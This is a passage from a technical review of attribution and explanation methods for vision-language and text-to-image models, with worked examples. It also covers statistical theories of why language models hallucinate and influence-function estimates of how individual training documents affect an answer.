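That is correct by the formula's definition, but it doesn't show that the models mostly guess from what usually goes with the words. The text includes the question, and without it the model has nothing to answer, so the text share reflects the text's role in defining the task as well as any language bias. One comparison in the study fits this reading. GQA balanced is a version of a question dataset with weaker language biases, so the text share should be lower there if it measured those biases. Parcalabescu and Frank report that it was higher. They attribute this to stronger biases in the unbalanced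 version, but that would predict a lower text share in the balanced one.

Accuracy tests in the same study give more direct evidence. BakLLaVA chose correctly 83% of the time on VALSE when asked which of two captions fitted a photograph. When asked whether a single caption fitted, it rejected every caption, right or wrong, and so scored 50%. It may have passed the easier test partly by choosing the more plausible sentence. The newer mPLUG-Owl3 scored 76% on the harder test. The two models' text shares on VQA differ by only two points, so text share barely indicates whether a model can check a caption against a picture.

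Averaging can also hide an effect. If a patch has a ratio of 0.4 for one output token and −0.4 for the next, its average is zero even though it affected both.

### Scoring pairs of words and patches

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, measure the interaction between each word and each patch. For patch i, word j and a subset S of the other parts, the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

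This is the banana calculation with other parts of the input already present. The *Shapley interaction index* averages it over all such subsets. With N parts in total, Wang and Wang define it as

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-2)!}{2\,(N-1)!}\;\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The 2 in the denominator halves the result, so the formula would give the green banana 0.375 instead of 0.75. The halving does not change the sign or how pairs compare. The other factors give each subset size the same total weight. However, the algorithm in the paper draws subsets uniformly, and a uniform draw from dozens of parts nearly always contains about half of them, so the algorithm would rarely test a pair in an almost empty or almost complete picture. Elsewhere Wang and Wang describe sampling by subset size, which could correct this.

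Wang and Wang cut each image into 49 patches and calculated the *synergy ratio*, which is the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. Their examples include right and wrong answers at both high and low ratios. In one, a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" with a ratio of 0.41. Wang and Wang suggest that the negative interactions filtered out misleading evidence from the white dog. In another, a model called a white bottle top orange with a ratio of 0.62, and they attribute the error to positive interactions with colourful objects nearby. Both explanations are plausible once the answer is known, but nobody could have predicted from the ratio whether the answer was right.

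The averages are also hard to interpret. Across 500 samples each, the ratio was 0.515 for VQA and 0.517 for diagnosing rare diseases from facial photographs. Estimates that were only random noise around zero, with no interactions, would give a ratio of about 0.5. The three diseases that Wang and Wang examined separately fall in the order they expected, from 0.61 for the one with the most distinctive facial features to 0.54 for the one with the least, but this order would come up by chance one time in six.

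In this study v(S) is the score of one answer from a fixed list, or the similarity of an image and a caption, so MultiSHAP has so far explained classifiers and matching models. An analyst could extend it to a generated answer by using the log-probability of the recorded text as v(S). When the model's answer is wrong, the analyst would still have to choose whether to explain that answer or the correct one. Wang and Wang say in one sentence that they explain the predicted answer and in the next that they explain the true one. For the bottle top, explaining the predicted answer would show what favoured "orange", while explaining the true one would show what favoured "white".

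### Hiding whole objects

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses the objects in an image as the input parts, since people do not usually think of a photograph as a grid of squares. Other models find and outline the objects, and PixelSHAP hides them in various combinations. It uses text embeddings to score each combination by how similar the new answer is to the original, then calculates Shapley values from these scores. It needs no probabilities or internal data from the model, so it works on commercial models.

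Goldshmidt compared three ways to hide an object in an image. Covering its exact outline leaves a silhouette, so a banana-shaped hole still suggests a banana. Covering the rectangle around it hides parts of neighbouring objects. The third method covers the rectangle but leaves any other objects inside it visible. For the test, GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph, in which objects were labelled, and named the object that mattered for the answer. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

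| Mask | PixelSHAP ranks the named object first | Fall in similarity when that mask hides the top-ranked object |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 59.6% | 22.7 |
| Whole rectangle | 58.1% | 29.1 |
| Rectangle that spares other objects | 67.5% | 25.6 |

The whole rectangle affected the answers most but was worst at finding the named object. A large effect can simply mean that the mask hid too much.

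With the third mask, PixelSHAP ranked the named object first for 60.6% of GPT-4o's answers, 52.7% of Llama 3.2 11B Vision's and 49.8% of LLaVA-1.5's. Always choosing the object nearest the centre of the picture would have scored 37.5%. PixelSHAP improved on that baseline by 12 to 15 percentage points for the two open models, Llama and LLaVA. The improvement of 23 to 30 points that Goldshmidt claims across models is true only of GPT-4o and Gemini.

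A more basic weakness is that the test measures whether PixelSHAP's ranking matches GPT-4o's judgment of which object should matter, not whether PixelSHAP found the object that the model used. If LLaVA answered "yellow" without looking at the banana, a faithful explanation would rank the banana low, and the test would count that as an error. Goldshmidt infers from the scores that the commercial models attend more precisely to the relevant objects. They may, but a model could also score lower because PixelSHAP explained it less faithfully, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

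As with the two birthdays, embeddings may miss the difference that matters. Hiding the banana could change the output from "yellow" to "green" but barely change the score.

### One map for each generated word

Li and colleagues focus on the way one generated word affects the map for the next. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, an ordinary map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Their method, the *Token Activation Map* (TAM), works as follows:

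1. Multiply each patch's vector in the language model by the output weights for "fork". The result is the logit that "fork" would get at that patch's position, and the method sets negative values to zero.
2. Make the same kind of map for every earlier word of the prompt and the answer, and average these maps, giving more weight to words closely related to "fork".
3. Multiply the average by the number that makes it fit the "fork" map as closely as possible, and subtract it.
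4. Smooth the remainder with a filter that removes isolated bright spots.

Suppose the original map for "fork" gives 3 to the plate's region and 5 to the fork's, and the average of the earlier maps gives 4 and 1. The best-fitting multiplier is (3 × 4 + 5 × 1)/(4² + 1²) = 1. Subtracting the scaled average leaves −1 for the plate, which is set to zero, and 4 for the fork.

Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 captioned photographs with outlined objects. One score measures the overlap between the map for a noun and the object's outline, as a share of their combined area. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this score was 21.2% with an ordinary map and 27.4% with TAM. A second score measures how much of the map stays dark for words such as "is" and "the", and it rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. A score combining the two improved on all seven models tested.

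These scores measure *plausibility*, or whether a map looks right to a person, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They decided against testing faithfulness because changing the image also changes the text that the model writes. Fixed-output scoring holds the text constant, which weakens this objection. They also call their subtraction "estimated causal inference", although it doesn't change the input. If the plate helped the model recognise the fork, the subtraction would remove that evidence and leave a neater map. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) adopts TAM for paintings and other artworks because of its accuracy in locating objects.

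### Searching for the evidence

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, hold the recorded answer fixed and change the image. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into regions that follow its colours and edges, 64 in the main setting. It scores a set of regions S by adding two quantities for the chosen tokens:

- how probable the tokens are when the model sees only S, which measures whether S is *sufficient*
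- how improbable they become when the model sees everything except S, which measures whether S is *necessary*

EAGLE first finds the region with the highest score, then the region that adds most to that score, and continues until it has ranked every region. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 comparisons, each of which needs the model's probabilities for two versions of the image.

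Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with TAM and IGOS++, a method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. *Insertion* is the word's average probability as regions are restored to a blank image in order of rank, and *deletion* is its average probability as they are removed from the full image in that order. The results below are for object words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

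| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Strongest point lies in the object's box | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 54% | 5 seconds |
| IGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67% | 53 seconds |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 78% | 436 seconds |

EAGLE leads in the first two columns partly because its search maximises almost the same quantities that insertion and deletion measure. The third column is a more independent check, and EAGLE leads there too. On the older LLaVA-1.5, the point TAM marked most strongly was in the correct box 18% of the time, compared with 81% for EAGLE. TAM reads the model's internal vectors directly, so its accuracy is limited by how well those vectors match locations in the image.

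Chen and colleagues describe EAGLE as a black-box method, but like other fixed-output methods, it needs token probabilities. It is also slow, though it used less memory than IGOS++ on whole captions (18 gigabytes compared with 97).

EAGLE also estimates whether a word depends on the image at all. A simple comparison between the full image and a blank one can mislead, because the probability may rise as the first regions appear and fall again as others are added. EAGLE instead follows the probability over the whole sequence. If pᵣ is the word's probability with the r highest-ranked regions visible, and k is the number of regions, the score is

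$$I=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\Bigl(p_r-\min_{1\le j\le k}p_j\Bigr).$$

Probabilities of 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.90 give a score of 0 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.50. The probability of "is" might stay at 0.98 throughout, which gives a score of zero.

However, the formula misses the effect of the first region because the sum starts with that region already visible. Suppose the first region shows enough of the green banana to raise the probability of "green" from 0.05 to 0.90, and the other regions don't change it. Every term is then zero, so "green" looks as independent of the image as "is". Starting the sequence with the blank image would fix this.

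### Sentences, chains of reasoning and video

A separate map for each token soon becomes too much to read. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023) proposes one explanation for a whole sentence, based on SHAP. This is easier to read, but it mixes the evidence for different words. For "A green banana lies beside a fork", the explanation would mark both the banana and the fork in the image as important, without showing which word each one supports.

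When a model reasons at length, its answer may depend mostly on its own earlier text. If it has already written "The skin looks green", a map linking the final "green" directly to the image would show little. *Tracing the Evidence* (preprint, September 2026) follows contributions backwards from selected tokens through earlier generated tokens, the prompt and the image, along direct and indirect paths. An indirect path could connect the final "green" to the sentence about the skin, and that sentence to the banana in the image.

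The evidence for these methods is much weaker for video and audio. Li and colleagues show clearer TAM maps for video, but only as examples, and they call audio under-explored. Goldshmidt leaves video to future work, and Wang and Wang leave both video and audio. One obstacle is the amount of computation. A clip of 32 frames with 64 regions each has 2,048 regions, and EAGLE's search would need about 2.1 million comparisons, instead of 2,080 for a single frame. Another obstacle is that an object hidden in one frame is usually visible in the next, so removing one region at a time would make almost every region look unimportant. An analyst would have to hide the same object throughout the clip.

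### From the prompt to the picture

In a text-to-image model, the input parts are the words of the prompt, and the target may be a region of the picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, combines the two through *cross-attention*. At each denoising step, every position in the unfinished image assigns a weight to every word. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), a study of gender bias, sets out the calculation:

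$$A_t=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The matrix Q contains a vector for each position in the image at step t, K contains a vector for each word, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Each column of Aₜ therefore contains the weights for one word at every image position.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) turn these columns into heat maps. Their method, DAAM, enlarges the maps to the size of the picture and combines them over all layers, attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and denoising steps. They tested it by comparing the maps for nouns with the outlines of objects, and by asking people to rate the maps for other kinds of words. They also used it to study mistakes, and found that pictures were worse when the prompt named two things of the same kind, such as two animals, and that the attention for adjectives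 spread too widely. In a picture of "a green banana on a table", the map for "green" might cover some of the table too.

DAAM's tests show that the map for "banana" tends to cover the banana, but they do not show what would happen without the word. The softmax forces the weights at each position to sum to one, so every position must attend to something even if no word affects it. There is some evidence that the maps influence at least the picture's layout. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that intervenes on these same maps to keep the layout while the wording changes.

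Averaging also discards information about time. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.9 for the first 10 of 50 steps and 0.1 for the rest, and another has 0.26 throughout. Both average 0.26, although the first may have shaped the layout and the second the details. *Attention Dynamics* therefore presents the maps step by step, and shows where two words compete for the same part of the picture. Some attention heads respond more than others to a given kind of concept, such as colour, so *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) combines their maps selectively instead of weighting all heads equally.

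Another approach is to change the prompt and measure how the picture changes. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis, does this for models that edit an existing image according to an instruction. Its method, gSMILE, runs the model on many variations of the input and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores, as *ContextCite* does. It measures how far each new output differs from the original with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the values in one set must be moved to match the other set. It also gives more weight to variations that are close in meaning to the original instruction.

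Given the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editing model InstructPix2Pix produced snowy scenes when "snowing" was included and scenes without snow when it was removed. Removing the word tests its effect directly, which an attention map does not do. But, as with *ContextCite*, a single score per word cannot show that two words matter only together. Editing a photograph is also easier to explain than generating a picture from scratch, because the original photograph determines most of the result.

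### What the starting noise explains

A text-to-image model usually starts from random noise instead of a photograph. In the original version of Stable Diffusion, the noise for a 512 × 512 pixel picture is 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 random numbers. If the prompt, the settings and all the noise are fixed, the model produces the same picture each time, apart from rounding differences. Some samplers add more noise at later steps, and an analyst who wants to repeat the run has to save that noise too.

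Suppose a user asks for "a green banana on a table" and gets a picture of the banana in a bowl. Suppose also that 10% of possible starting noises produce a bowl with this prompt, but only 2% do without the word "green". The word "green" then explains why the chance of a bowl was 10% rather than 2%. As with "March 12", only the random draw explains why this picture was among the 10% with a bowl.

A DAAM map can obscure this, because the map for "banana" shows where the banana is and a reader may take it as an explanation of why the banana is there. The matrix Q comes from the unfinished image, which developed from the noise. With different noise, the banana may appear on the other side, and its map will move with it. Since the word is the same in both cases, it cannot explain which side the banana is on.

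An analyst can keep the noise fixed and change the prompt, as when replaying text generation with recorded noise. If removing "green" also removes the bowl, the word made the difference for that noise. When replaying text, the analyst often has to assume how the decoder used its random numbers. This method avoids that assumption because the noise is an actual input to the model. The result applies only to that noise, and a different noise might give a bowl with both prompts or with neither.

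To explain how often bowls appear, the analyst needs many noise samples, and it helps to use the same set for both prompts. If each picture's score has variance σ² and the noise samples are independent, the difference between two pictures' scores has variance 2σ². If using the same noise for both prompts gives scores with a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 2σ²(1 − 0.8) = 0.4σ², so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision.

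An analyst can also attribute parts of a picture to its starting noise. The random number that selected "March" in a text generator cannot be divided into meaningful parts, but a picture's starting noise is laid out in two dimensions like the picture itself. The analyst can replace the noise in one area, keep the rest and the prompt the same, and see whether the bowl disappears. Repeating this for different areas gives a map of which parts of the noise the bowl depended on. The map locates a cause outside the prompt, but it would not give the user a reason for the bowl, because the numbers in that area were drawn at random.

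## Why training produces hallucinations

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. When a classifier mislabels a photograph, an attribution may show which part of the picture led to the error, but a model can hallucinate even when nothing in the input is misleading. Suppose a model is asked "When is Orla Fenwick's birthday?" and hallucinates the answer "March 12". The question contains no mistake, so scoring its words would not reveal one that led to the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause in how developers train and test these models.

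### False to the source or false to the facts

Suppose a user pastes in a parish newsletter that gives Fenwick's birthday as March 12, and the model answers "June 3". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer that contradicts the prompt an *intrinsic* hallucination. An *extrinsic* hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. An answer can contradict the prompt and still be true, as "June 3" would be if the newsletter had a misprint and Fenwick was born on that day.

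*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) similarly distinguishes *closed-domain* hallucinations, which are unsupported by a document the user supplied, from *open-domain* ones, which are unsupported by the training data. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, because a developer who can check statements against the document can filter out the unsupported ones. Their theory therefore covers only open-domain hallucinations.

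Some intrinsic errors come from how a model represents text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one D.

In an open-domain example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

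### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala explain such answers with an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses a sample to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Two hundred people appear once each, and 80 better-known people appear ten times each. A statement picked at random then has a 20% chance of being about someone the other 999 don't mention. The *Good–Turing estimate* is therefore that the next birthday statement from the same source has a 20% chance of being about someone new. The true value of this probability is called the *missing mass*.

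In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate its source by predicting text. If 20% of the source's birthday statements concern people outside the training data, about 20% of a good imitation's birthday statements will too. The model cannot work out these dates because birthdays follow no rule, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all these statements will be false. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

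The *singleton rate* is a share of statements rather than people, so it is 20% in the example even though 200 of the 280 people, or 71%, appear only once. The model may remember all 200 of those birthdays correctly, but their number still matters because it indicates how much the training text has missed. The 20% is illustrative and was not measured from a real training set.

A larger training set may not reduce hallucination much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

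### From generating answers to judging them

The 2025 paper reaches the same result by a more general route, which starts from an apparently easier task. Given a statement, the model has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the source, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

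$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err with the subscript "iiv" ("is it valid") is the share of test statements the model misjudges. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the source gives them.

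The proof considers the two ways to misjudge a statement:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at more than twice the rate at which they count in the test.
- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Suppose the source gives the rejected valid statements a total probability of q, so they make up q/2 of the test. The model's total probability for everything it rejects is within δ of q. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, because each gets at most 1/|E|. At least q − |V|/|E| − δ therefore goes to errors.

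Adding the two cases gives the bound. For example, if 1,000 people are equally common in the source but absent from the training data, there are 1,000 valid birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. A model with no information about the dates gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. It therefore rejects every statement and misjudges the valid half of the test. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 0.0027 = 0.9973, and the actual error rate is 364/365, which rounds to the same number.

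For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where E with the subscript c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third allows for an unrepresentative training sample. The table shows its size for a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model.

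| Training examples | Third term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

The "at least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. The bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. Unlike the 2023 theory, this version allows for prompts and for answers such as "I don't know". Adding more of those answers to the training data does not remove the errors.

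### Why calibration matters

A program that repeats a random training document makes no errors if the documents contain none. The bound allows this because the program is miscalibrated. In the example with 1,000 birthday statements, it gives the statements it has seen a combined probability of 1, while the source gives them about 0.8. So δ is about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

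Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. Its objective, *cross-entropy loss*, is the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives a text x. If the model gives the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the loss, and δ is the rate at which the loss would change. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, its δ is therefore zero at a minimum of the loss. But the argument uses the average loss over the source, not over the training documents alone. A program that repeats the training documents would have the lowest loss on them, so a model that memorises its training data can be miscalibrated.

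OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 partly support the assumption. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities were close to its actual accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

The bound applies to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

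### Assumptions and objections

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contains no falsehoods and at most one fact per document, and that the model writes without a prompt. They chose this setting because errors in the data or unusual prompts should only make hallucination more common. They also assume *regularity*, which is harder to defend. In its simplest form, this means that every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that the theory also defines facts unusually, as any statements the source could produce. If a model trained on Wikipedia generates a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, that counts as a hallucination.

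Das and Srivastava ask whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define *innovation* as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, since all its training statements are true by assumption. Under a regularity assumption, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, and more training data alone cannot prevent this. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also makes fewer new statements.

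That conclusion depends on the regularity assumption. A model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together also produces a new statement. Kalai and Vempala exclude such *systematic* facts, which follow from rules, and apply their theory only to *arbitrary* ones such as birthdays.

Science falls between the two. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that regularity leaves almost no room for discoveries, even though existing data makes some unseen chemical formulas more plausible than others. They replace regularity with a "frontier" of candidates, each with an intermediate chance of being true. If that chance is 10%, a model will make, on average, one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

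Researchers tested the link between once-seen facts and new statements by training models on datasets with different shares of such facts. The models had to propose chemical formulas or changes to DNA sequences, and the correct answers dated from after their knowledge cutoffs. More once-seen facts consistently led to more discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The results support the link but also show that new statements can be true.

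Other theorists study hallucination without this statistical model of the source. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows an algorithm to keep making errors forever but limits how often it makes them. It proves that an algorithm can generate some collections of languages only if it is allowed a higher hallucination rate, and that it cannot generate others at any rate.

The singleton bound also fails to predict invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publications usually appear many times in training data, on personal web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They illustrate such a failure with a *trigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She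 lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has to complete them in the same way. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, however much training data it has.

Even where the bound holds, it does not explain any individual answer. Its terms are counts over the whole training set and a property of the model's whole distribution, and none is specific to Orla Fenwick. With a singleton rate of 20%, "March 12" might be a guess about someone the training data never mentioned or correctly recalled from one obituary. If it is a guess, the theory explains why the model would give a date, but not why it gave March 12.

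### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more useful, and this *post-training* could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at Fenwick's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

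One remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile only above 75%. The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues also propose an *open rubric*, in which each question includes the penalty so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly.

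*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, includes an experiment with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered normally and then with a consistency check, in which each model wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. Each share of wrong answers below is the reported score without a penalty minus the reported score with a penalty of 1.

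| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other three models. It also reduced accuracy for all four, so using it would count against a developer on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With a penalty of 1, it improved every model's score. The comparison between models is less reliable, because the researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs. All four models date from 2025, and rates on difficult trivia questions do not show how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use.

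The check would probably have caught the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave, because the dates changed between answers. It would miss a wrong date that the model gives every time, which can happen with greedy decoding.

Stating the penalty in the questions also helped. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

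These results show that accuracy scores discourage at least one useful fix, but not how much of the guessing comes from such scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models to maximise different scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### Changing the training data

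Controlled experiments can test possible causes more directly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts seen only once in training increased. Giving extra training weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, made the model less calibrated and halved hallucination in some cases. Both results fit the theory, in which a larger δ lowers the guaranteed error rate, but a dataset of roughly 5,000 examples is tiny compared with a real training set.

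Training a model on new facts after pretraining can also cause hallucinations. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024), which Kalai and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. A developer who stopped fine-tuning early could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who continued.

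A model may also get a fact wrong even though the fact is in its training data. If the training text mentions a footballer, Tom Fenwick, a hundred times as often as Orla Fenwick, a model asked for Orla's birthday might give Tom's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*. When a question combines several conditions, here a surname and a first name, the more common one can dominate the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models hallucinated more when the dominant condition was much more common than the other, and when its description was longer.

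*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the hallucination rate rises linearly with the logarithm of relative popularity. For example, if raising relative popularity from 10:1 to 20:1 added five percentage points, raising it to 40:1 would add another five. The paper finds the same relationship for the length of the knowledge and the size of the model, so a larger model would make more errors of this kind.

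Overshadowing can explain a single answer better than the singleton bound, because it points to a specific competing fact. An analyst can check whether "March 12" is Tom's birthday, and whether the date changes when the question describes Orla without her surname. Zhang and colleagues used overshadowing to predict hallucinations, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 82%. They also changed the decoding method to counteract the dominant condition, which reduced hallucination by 11.2% to 39.4%, depending on the model and dataset.

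Diffusion models can generate images unlike anything in their training data for another reason, which Aithal and colleagues (2024) call *mode interpolation*. A *mode* is a cluster of similar training examples, and the model produces something that lies between two of them. A calculation with single numbers instead of images shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the training values are −1 and half are 1, and the model sees a value x to which someone has added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the original value is

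$$\hat x_0=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

When σ is 0.1, this estimate jumps from −0.96 at x = −0.02 to 0.96 at x = 0.02. A neural network may learn a smoother curve, and its denoising steps can then leave a sample at, say, 0.2, which matches no training value. In an image, the equivalent would be a shape partway between two shapes in the training images. More copies of the same two values would not help, because the network has already trained on both many times.

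## Tracing a hallucination to training documents

*Training-data attribution* traces an answer, such as "March 12", to particular documents by working out how the probability of that answer would change if a given document had been missing from the training data. The direct test is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the probabilities. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers usually estimate the change instead.

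### Estimating the effect of one document

The standard estimate, the *influence function*, comes from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over N documents. Suppose a document z gets a small extra weight ε:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

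At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H·dθ*/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Let f be the target, here the log-probability of "March 12". Solving for dθ*/dε and applying the chain rule gives the influence of z on f:

$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

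Each factor has a separate meaning:

- **The document's gradient, ∇L(z).** With the minus sign, this is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the document more likely.
- **The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹.** It shrinks the movement in directions where the average loss rises steeply, because the other documents hold the parameters in place there. In flat directions, one document can move them further.
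- **The target's gradient, ∇f.** This is how much the log-probability of "March 12" responds to each movement.

Removing a document corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated change in f is −I/N, where I is the influence.

A toy model shows how a false birthday can come from true ones. Suppose the model predicts the month from a person's surname and the day from their first name. Its training data gives the birthdays of ten Fenwicks, two of them born in March, and of twenty Orlas, two of them born on the 12th. None of these people is Orla Fenwick, whose real birthday is October 9. The model gives "March 12" a probability of 2/10 × 2/20 = 0.02. The table shows how removing one document changes the log-probability.

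| Document removed | Influence estimate | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A Fenwick born in March | −0.40 | −0.59 |
| An Orla born on the 12th | −0.45 | −0.64 |
| A Fenwick born in another month | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| An Orla born on another day | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Nadia Petrov, born on March 12 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate ranks the documents correctly but understates the largest effects, because it extends a straight line from ε = 0. It is less accurate for groups of documents. The estimates for the two March Fenwicks add up to −0.80, which would leave "March 12" with a probability of 0.009, but retraining without either one gives a probability of zero.

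### Approximations for language models

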